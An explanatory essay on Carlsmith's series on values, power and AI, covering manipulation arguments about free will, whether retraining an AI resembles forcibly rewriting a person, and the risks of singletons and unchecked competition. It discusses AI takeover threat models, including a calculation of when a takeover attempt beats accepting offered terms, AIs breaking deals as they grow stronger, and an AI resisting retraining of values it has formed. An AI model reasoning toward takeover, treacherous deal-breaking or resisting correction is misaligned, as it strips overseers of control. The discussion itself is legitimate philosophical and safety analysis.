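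Philosophers have tested compatibilism with many stories about manipulated agents, which De Marco and Cyr (2024) survey in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Alfred Mele's story about a man called Ernie closely resembles Bob's. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, which means that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she knows enough about both to predict it. She puts together a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a sane and self-controlled man who will bring about the event after deliberating rationally. Mele's zygote argument has two premises and a conclusion:

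1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, his origin does not differ significantly from that of any normal human in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Markus Schlosser notes that many philosophers consider this the strongest manipulation argument against compatibilism. Mele himself is undecided about the first premise. John Martin Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), rejects it by starting from an ordinary case. John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident when their contraception fails, and thirty years later he acts for reasons of his own. A compatibilist will say that Ernie is responsible, and the failed contraception is plainly irrelevant to that. Now suppose that John and Mary wanted a child, or a child with particular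 traits, or even that they chose the moment of conception so that he would one day do this very thing. Fischer can't see how any of these changes would take away Ernie's responsibility, and he thinks putting Diana in the parents' place makes no further difference. He admits that someone who starts with Diana can reason in the opposite direction and come to doubt everybody's freedom, and he calls the result a stalemate.

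In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) asks what makes Ernie unfree. If the answer is determinism alone, the argument is circular. If Diana's planning is part of the answer, then Ernie differs from ordinary people and the second premise fails. Mickelson suggests instead that, whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic, Ernie is unfree because he didn't create himself, which is also true of everyone else.

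The zygote argument therefore can't show that Bob is less free than other people. According to its second premise, Ernie is no less free than everyone else in his universe, so a critic who relies on it may conclude that nobody is free, but not that Bob's maker took something away from him. A stronger objection to Carlsmith would accept the first premise and reject the second. On this view, ordinary causes leave us free, but being part of another agent's plan does not. De Marco and Cyr describe views of this kind. Mele's defence of his second premise is a good reply to them. He imagines a similar universe in which blind forces produce exactly the same zygote, which grows into a man who lives exactly the same life as Ernie. It is hard to see why only one of these two men would be free.

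Another of Mele's characters, Sally, is more like Alice. She is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values with a killer's while she sleeps. She wakes up, thinks it over and murders her neighbour. Many people judge that she isn't responsible, and some compatibilists agree because the psychologists bypassed her own capacities. Carlsmith's argument about your brain and circumstances doesn't support this judgment, because a rewritten Alice could have the same kind of brain as Bob and would then be just as free. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt accepts this consequence, since he thinks a person's freedom doesn't depend on where their motives came from. If he is right, Alice is wronged because someone changed her against her will, not because she ends up less free.

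### Values without the Tao

Lewis thinks an anti-realist could have no reason beyond impulse for choosing Bob over Alice, even if Bob is free. Carlsmith disagrees. People who could remake human nature could refuse to replace their love of joy with a love of rocks and suffering, because they don't want the world full of rocks and suffering that would follow. Lewis would object that they are using their love of joy to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith accepts that anti-realists have nothing outside themselves to judge by, but he thinks they are confused only if they imagine that they are consulting the Tao. Being able to change what you will value later doesn't cancel what you value now, just as deciding to call cats "dogs" from tomorrow doesn't stop you talking sensibly about dogs today.

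This shows that conditioners *could* keep their values. Lewis also doubted that history contained a single example of someone who stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it benevolently. Carlsmith's argument doesn't address this doubt, and he considers it a very serious concern that people who see their values as raw material might destroy what is precious in them.

Someone who finds all this presumptuous might prefer to leave future values alone, but other people would still try to shape them. Lewis would presumably call those people tyrants too, so on his view the only way to avoid tyranny is to let values change naturally, without any planning. Carlsmith sees some appeal in this, because domination needs an agent on each side and a spreading mutation isn't an agent. But smallpox and dementia are natural too, which is the deep atheist's reason for not trusting nature.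 Carlsmith doesn't want to rely entirely on that reason, and adds that people are part of nature, so their choices are also natural. Unplanned change therefore has no special claim to be right, though this doesn't favour planning either, since tyrants are also part of nature.

### AI training and the dart

Carlsmith's replies don't justify rewriting someone who already exists, and he thinks AI training may come close to that. People on LessWrong who are accused of wanting to brainwash AIs often answer that aligning an AI is like creating Bob. Carlsmith says this might be true if engineers could program a mind from scratch without mistakes. In practice they train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its internal connections until the network behaves as they want. During training, the network may develop values of its own and not want them changed. Further training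 would then be more like breaking into Alice's house.

The comparison with Alice is closer if a half-trained system matters morally and has wishes as definite as hers. Early in training, it may be more like the small child, with no settled wishes to override. But Carlsmith finds it very plausible that a system will form unwelcome values before training ends, especially if alignment turns out to be hard.

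Carlsmith thinks it is sometimes justified to change someone's values against their will. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and you can stop him only with a dart that will permanently make him kind and loving, a change he would never agree to. Carlsmith says you may fire it, and that you should choose it over bullets if you have both. The dart is justified because the Nazi is about to commit murder, not merely because his values differ from yours. Firing it at a law-abiding woman who stacks boxes of paperclips in her backyard would be very different. Similarly, developers may be justified in retraining an AI so that it doesn't kill people, especially if they have no other safe and peaceful option. But that doesn't justify continuing to retrain it into an ideal servant once people are safe, if the AI wants to stay as it is.

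The weak point of this analogy is timing. The Nazi is already attacking, while developers will usually want to retrain a system *before* it attacks anyone, because tests suggest that it might. We don't normally let people use force against someone for that reason. If suspicion were enough, a company could retrain almost any AI it liked, and the dart case doesn't justify that.

### Carlsmith's tests

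Choosing who will exist can be tyrannical even if nobody alters an existing mind. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. The copies never had other values to lose, they are glad to exist, and by compatibilist standards they are free. So even if created people are free and glad to exist, that doesn't settle whether their creator acted well.

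Carlsmith has no complete theory of when shaping values is tyranny, but he offers some tests. If the agents already exist, it matters whether they consent to something that may change their values, whether they understand what it involves, and whether they are free to leave. The method of influence matters too. Carlsmith is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by gradient descent on his brain, although both have physical effects on it. An anti-realist doesn't think moral argument leads to a truth independent of us, but can still prefer it to propaganda because it lets the listener understand what is happening and refuse. A realist needs these tests as well, because even if some values were objectively true, that wouldn't make it right to force them into people's heads.

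Someone who doesn't exist yet can't consent to anything, so Carlsmith asks whether the new agents might be unhappy with their existence or their values, whether their makers can meet their obligations to the agents, and whether other people might object. The makers' obligations could be heavy. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that we would probably owe AIs with human-grade minds more moral consideration than we owe human strangers.

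Carlsmith also wants the process behind these choices to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate, and he wants humanity to become much wiser before making any irreversible ones. The dictator clearly fails this test, because he excludes everyone else alive. But the test doesn't fully answer Lewis, since even the fairest process excludes people who haven't been born. One reader of the essay proposed letting each generation revoke its predecessors' choices as far as possible, provided it can't stop the next generation from doing the same. That would help if later generations still wanted to choose differently, but the dictator's copies would have this right and not want to use it.

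## Balance of power between a single ruler and unchecked competition

People can't choose the future's values fairly if one ruler has already seized control, or if competition has already pushed aside everyone who cared about fairness. Carlsmith discusses both dangers in *When "yang" goes wrong*. He takes them from "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander.

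### Moloch and Stalin

Alexander names uncoordinated competition after Moloch, the biblical god to whom parents sacrificed their children. Competitors win by having power, and power has no particular connection with goodness, so a competitor improves its chances whenever it trades something good for more power. For example, a factory that pays to keep a river clean may lose its customers to one that doesn't. After enough rounds, the survivors will mostly be those that traded whatever they could for power.

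Somebody with enough power could stop the race, but then, in Alexander's words, "you risk Stalin". He calls this a really hard problem, but by the end of his essay he wants a "Gardener" over the entire universe who optimizes for human values, because he sees no other way to stop competition from eroding them. He would give the job to humans, or to something that at least respects them, and isn't asking for it himself.

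The gardener is one version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictator or a democratic world government, but no outside rival could stop it. Bostrom has also described a "vulnerable world", in which some technology makes catastrophe certain unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably prevent crime, no global body can solve coordination problems, and a few people would kill everyone if they could. Carlsmith treats the vulnerable world as a special case because, by definition, it ends in disaster without much stronger control.

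Yudkowsky thinks somebody has to use AI to perform a "pivotal act" that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He doesn't advocate doing this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do. A group able to disable every rival's computers might well be able to disable their armies too, and everyone else would have to hope that it gave up its power afterwards.

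Carlsmith leaves open how much central power to risk against which threats, though he calls it "a question to really not get wrong". He thinks people argue about central control too much from mood and too little from the facts of each case. He isn't opposed to strong regulation as such. In a footnote he says that building bioweapons in your basement should be illegal, that regulating nuclear weapons is fine, and that he would accept similar rules for AI if the same reasons apply. But an ordinary government that voters can remove is able to ban basement bioweapons, and Alexander's gardener is a very different sort of institution.

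The case against competition also has gaps. Carlsmith notes that it depends on how much being good disadvantages a competitor, how well smarter agents would coordinate, and where our economy is heading. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid Moloch's traps. Some "accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible, expect free markets to produce a lot of happy, conscious life, and evidence could settle whether they are right. Carlsmith reserves his moral objection for the extreme form of accelerationism, which he associates with the writer Nick Land and which sides with whatever turns out to be strongest. Anyone who held that view would have to approve of the winner even if it ran death camps or was a swarm of self-copying machines that ate people.

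### Suspicion of people who seek power

In the simplified story that Carlsmith draws from Yudkowsky, capable agents normally want power, and what matters is whose values it serves. Carlsmith contrasts this with an older liberal suspicion of people who seek power. If you hear that Bob is seeking power, you probably start to worry about him, even if you think all agents seek it. Many people want money and status for their own sake, whatever they say they plan to do with them, and people learned terrible lessons in the twentieth century about rulers who meant to remake society. Checks and balances, individual rights and open societies are partly a response to such lessons. Carlsmith says that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, meet the same suspicion, and that explaining their goal doesn't dispel it. He believes that most of them are sincere, but finds that sincerity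 can be scary too.

Advanced AI might weaken the arguments for caution that rest on ignorance, but ignorance is only one reason to fear concentrated power. If planned economies failed because the planners knew too little, better computers might make them work. Similarly, you might defer to Lincoln today because he is wiser than you, but if you could both become as wise as you liked, only your values would still set you apart, and you would probably trust your own. Neither argument addresses the danger of disagreeing with a ruler like Stalin, which would have remained even if better computers had made his economy more productive.

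### Living together without the same values

The fear that AIs' values will ruin the future can extend to the values of every other human. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith concludes that much of the problem comes from imagining *any* agent who becomes dictator of everything and then optimizes as hard as possible. People had different goals before AI too, but society has ways to stop any one person from gaining absolute power. These include shared norms, checks and balances, and the threat of force. Alignment is therefore partly about who holds power, as well as what AIs value.

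The sixth essay applies the same thought to boundaries. Carlsmith finds that only hard power and ethics protect boundaries in Yudkowsky's picture. Your house is fairly safe partly because the police may come if someone breaks in, and partly because most of your neighbours wouldn't break in anyway. The AIs that Yudkowsky fears have all the power and lack the ethics, so nothing protects anyone's house from them. An AI that respected boundaries for their own sake would need less policing, and firm checks would limit the damage an AI with bad values could do.

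Carlsmith warns that thinking about power in this way isn't much comfort, because AI might destroy the balance on which people now rely. He also thinks it gives false comfort to people who consider the problem solved because they expect many AIs with different values instead of a single AI that takes over. One AI might want staples and another thumbtacks, and they could trade and fight in a complicated society of their own after all the humans were dead. Variety also doesn't make it likely that one of them will share our values. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, so few sets of values are close enough to ours that adding more AIs with badly aimed values hardly improves the odds.

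Vasco Grilo, a commenter, asked whether human survival is the right test. Neanderthals died out, and he doesn't take this as significant evidence that the world became much less valuable. He cares instead about whether some intelligent beings still want to increase welfare and can do so. Few humans facing extinction would find that consoling. Carlsmith's second limit, that goodness needs enough hard power to protect itself, also still applies, because those beings would need that power as much as humans do.

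Carlsmith denies that goodness must rule everything, or treat others as a paperclipper would. But he doesn't want readers to mistake his sympathy for tolerance for a dislike of strength. He opens the closing essay of the series by defending power used well. He praises discipline, growth and technology, and points out that one person's gain in wealth or power need not be another's loss. He also thinks that some things are simply bad, and that sometimes the right response is to fight them or, if there is no better option, to kill them. His standard examples are cancer cells and invading Nazi soldiers. The tolerance he defends has sometimes survived only because people fought for it, and he recalls visiting the Second World War memorial in Washington, where each of four thousand gold stars stands for a hundred American dead.

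### Whether more agents mean more danger

In a comment on Carlsmith's fifth essay, Matthew Barnett agreed that people would probably fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to them. He rejected the stronger claim that each additional powerful agent with different values makes our situation worse. If human values differ as much as Carlsmith supposes in the essay, ordinary population growth constantly adds such agents. But Barnett doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. His share of power would be larger, but there would be less trade and fewer inventions.

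Carlsmith doubts that 8 billion humans would be better off alone than sharing the world with 72 billion human-level AIs. He also doubts that his values would suffer if humans instead lived alongside 8 billion AIs that were, on average, nine times as powerful as a human. In either case, humans would have roughly a tenth of the total power.

Barnett is right that a shrinking share isn't harmful in itself. But new humans are born helpless, grow up among the people already here, and mostly come to care at least a little about strangers. Population growth would look much worse if every newcomer would rob you as soon as it was safe. Barnett makes exceptions for AIs that are warlike, that aren't integrated into our culture, or that form a natural coalition against humans. Those exceptions cover much of what Yudkowsky fears, so anyone who already expects such AIs has little reason to be reassured.

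### The practical case for fair terms

Carlsmith defends tolerance mainly on ethical grounds, but he thinks it also has practical benefits. Secure boundaries save resources otherwise wasted on conflict, and free societies attract talent. For example, many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the Manhattan Project and not for the Nazis. Alexander represents this kind of power as a god, Elua, whose enemies keep having accidents that nobody can quite explain. Carlsmith suggests that evolution and history favoured cooperation under certain conditions and shaped what we love, so it isn't very surprising if the things we love turn out to be powerful.

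Those conditions usually include roughly comparable power, since someone who can take whatever they want has less reason to bargain. Yudkowsky expects that either AIs or humans will end up with all the power. Carlsmith thinks there may well be crucial stages before that when neither side clearly dominates. Offering fair terms to AIs with different values could then give them a reason to help build a shared future. Humans wouldn't have to force possibly unwilling AIs to work for human values alone, and nobody would have to trust a single concentration of power, human or artificial.

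A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the balance. Suppose an AI values complete control at 1 and a failed attempt to seize it at 0. It values the terms that humans offer at *s*, somewhere in between. If an attempt would succeed with probability *p*, its expected value is also *p*. An AI that cares only about results then does better to accept the terms when

*s* > *p*

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. If a takeover has a 30% chance of success, any terms worth more than 0.3 to the AI are enough. If the chance is 99%, humans would have to offer it nearly everything, unless its satisfaction levels off quickly, in which case a small share of the world's resources might be worth close to 1. People can therefore encourage cooperation by offering generous terms and by improving security so that a takeover is less likely to succeed. The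 AI must also believe that humans will keep their promise, which is difficult if they could delete or retrain it next year.

Carlsmith leaves the details for another time, including what fair terms would be and who would enforce them. Competition between AI companies wouldn't create the necessary balance by itself. Several companies of similar strength might stop any one of them from taking over, but if their AIs were all indifferent to people and could cooperate, humans might still have nothing to bargain with.

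### Truces that last only as long as the balance

Carlsmith calls the arrangement that is useful between parties of comparable power a modus vivendi, a way for opponents to live together. The political philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), used the same phrase for a kind of peace that he thought liberals should not settle for. His model is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would do it more harm than good, but would pursue its aims at the other's expense if circumstances changed. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had a similar truce, since both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion. Rawls wanted an "overlapping consensus" instead, in which people with different beliefs each have their own moral reasons to support the same political principles and would keep supporting those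 principles even if their own group became dominant.

This is a serious problem for the practical case. As AIs become more capable, *p* rises, and terms that were good enough when it was 0.3 are no longer good enough at 0.9. An AI that expects to grow stronger could accept a generous deal now and break it later.

Carlsmith's ethical case doesn't have this weakness, because a nice agent respects others even when it no longer needs to. The practical case may still give people time to produce such agents. Rawls thought a truce could gradually become a real consensus. His example was religious toleration, which people first accepted reluctantly and later came to believe in. That took generations. AIs might change much faster, and nothing guarantees that living under fair terms would change them in the right direction.

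Even AIs that sincerely value norms might lose to AIs that don't. In a comment on Carlsmith's sixth essay, Steven Byrnes imagined one agent that cares only about the distant future and another that also cares about following norms. Other things being equal, the distant future should look more like what the first agent wants, because that agent can drop the norms whenever they get in its way. This is the Moloch argument again, except that here competitors give up respect for boundaries.

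Byrnes doesn't think powerful AIs must be ruthless. He believes an AI could invent technology and improve itself while keeping a stable preference for norms, much as humans do. He isn't sure how decisive the disadvantage would be, but he gives further reasons why cooperation might stop being worthwhile. Nanobots that ignore boundaries may be much easier to build than defences against them. A human who wants allies has to charm them or share the spoils, whereas an AI could make more copies of itself, perhaps on chips taken from other AIs.

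Carlsmith points out that people make deals with those they trust not to grab power at the first opportunity, so someone who refuses to cheat may do better than someone who decides each time whether cheating would benefit them. That advantage disappears if nobody can tell the two apart. It also helps little against an agent strong enough to manage without partners.

### Military power and liberal order

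*The technology of liberalism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge that builds on Carlsmith's series, suggests that liberal order depends heavily on who is useful to rulers in war and at work. It draws on *Anarchy as Architect*, a paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons required scarce metal, so a small military elite could rule everyone else. Iron was plentiful, and rulers needed larger groups to fight for them. Armoured knights concentrated power again until cheap firearms made mass armies important. Most modern Western democratic institutions date from the age of mass armies, when states also came to depend on skilled and literate workers. Machines that can both fight and work would remove the need for these soldiers and workers.

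One reader of the essay thought that only the military half of this matters, because a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive. On this view, the ability to hurt the strong in return protects ordinary people. The reader expected AI weapons to favour the strong and saw no way to stay optimistic.

The pattern is suggestive, but it can't be the whole explanation. Stalin needed millions of soldiers and skilled workers but was still a tyrant. Ordinary people have some leverage over a ruler who depends on them, though they may not manage to use it. If AI removes that leverage, liberal institutions will depend much more on whether those in power believe in them.

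*The technology of liberalism* recommends building technologies that make boundaries easier to defend. Encryption, for example, takes almost no time to apply and can take centuries to break. Vaccines and germ-killing ultraviolet light could protect people from engineered diseases, which governments might otherwise use as an excuse to centralize power. But some central power has to remain to enforce people's rights, and everyone who wants power will try to capture it. Democracy makes this less dangerous by letting citizens dismiss a government.

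Another reader gave a real case of partial centralization, in which the United States and the Soviet Union acted together to keep other countries from acquiring large nuclear arsenals. The reader called the result a limited form of world government. It held back civilian nuclear energy, but it restrained a dangerous technology without putting one ruler in charge of everything. This is close to the sort of control that Carlsmith's footnote accepts, although it depended on two rivals who already had overwhelming power.

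### Carlsmith's later work on competition and restraint

Carlsmith returned to Moloch in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, which he published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. He sought the hardest version of the problem, in which good values are inherently disadvantaged. *The technology of liberalism* reports his point that the best way to pursue goodness is unlikely to be exactly the best way to pursue power, so goodness tends to lose ground when competition is completely free.

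A common reply is "strategy-stealing", the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and so keep their share of influence. Carlsmith discusses several ways this could fail. According to an automated summary posted under the transcript, he considers a "locust world" where competition has stripped away much of what people care about, though intelligence, consciousness or cooperation might survive because they are useful. The summary also reports that he wants more work on alternatives to the view that competition will turn out fine once people have solved alignment. Aligned AIs would still have to compete, and an owner in a hurry might prefer a more ruthless AI.

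Since joining Anthropic, Carlsmith has also written about slowing AI down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, speaking for himself and not the company. He distinguishes "capability restraint", which means holding back what AI can do, from progress in making AI safe and evaluating its risks. Restraint matters to the argument for fair terms because it could prolong the period in which humans still have something to bargain with. But a slowdown that covers everyone requires either an agreement that rivals can verify or an authority strong enough to impose the slowdown. If it relies on an authority, people would again have to decide how much they trust whoever holds that power.
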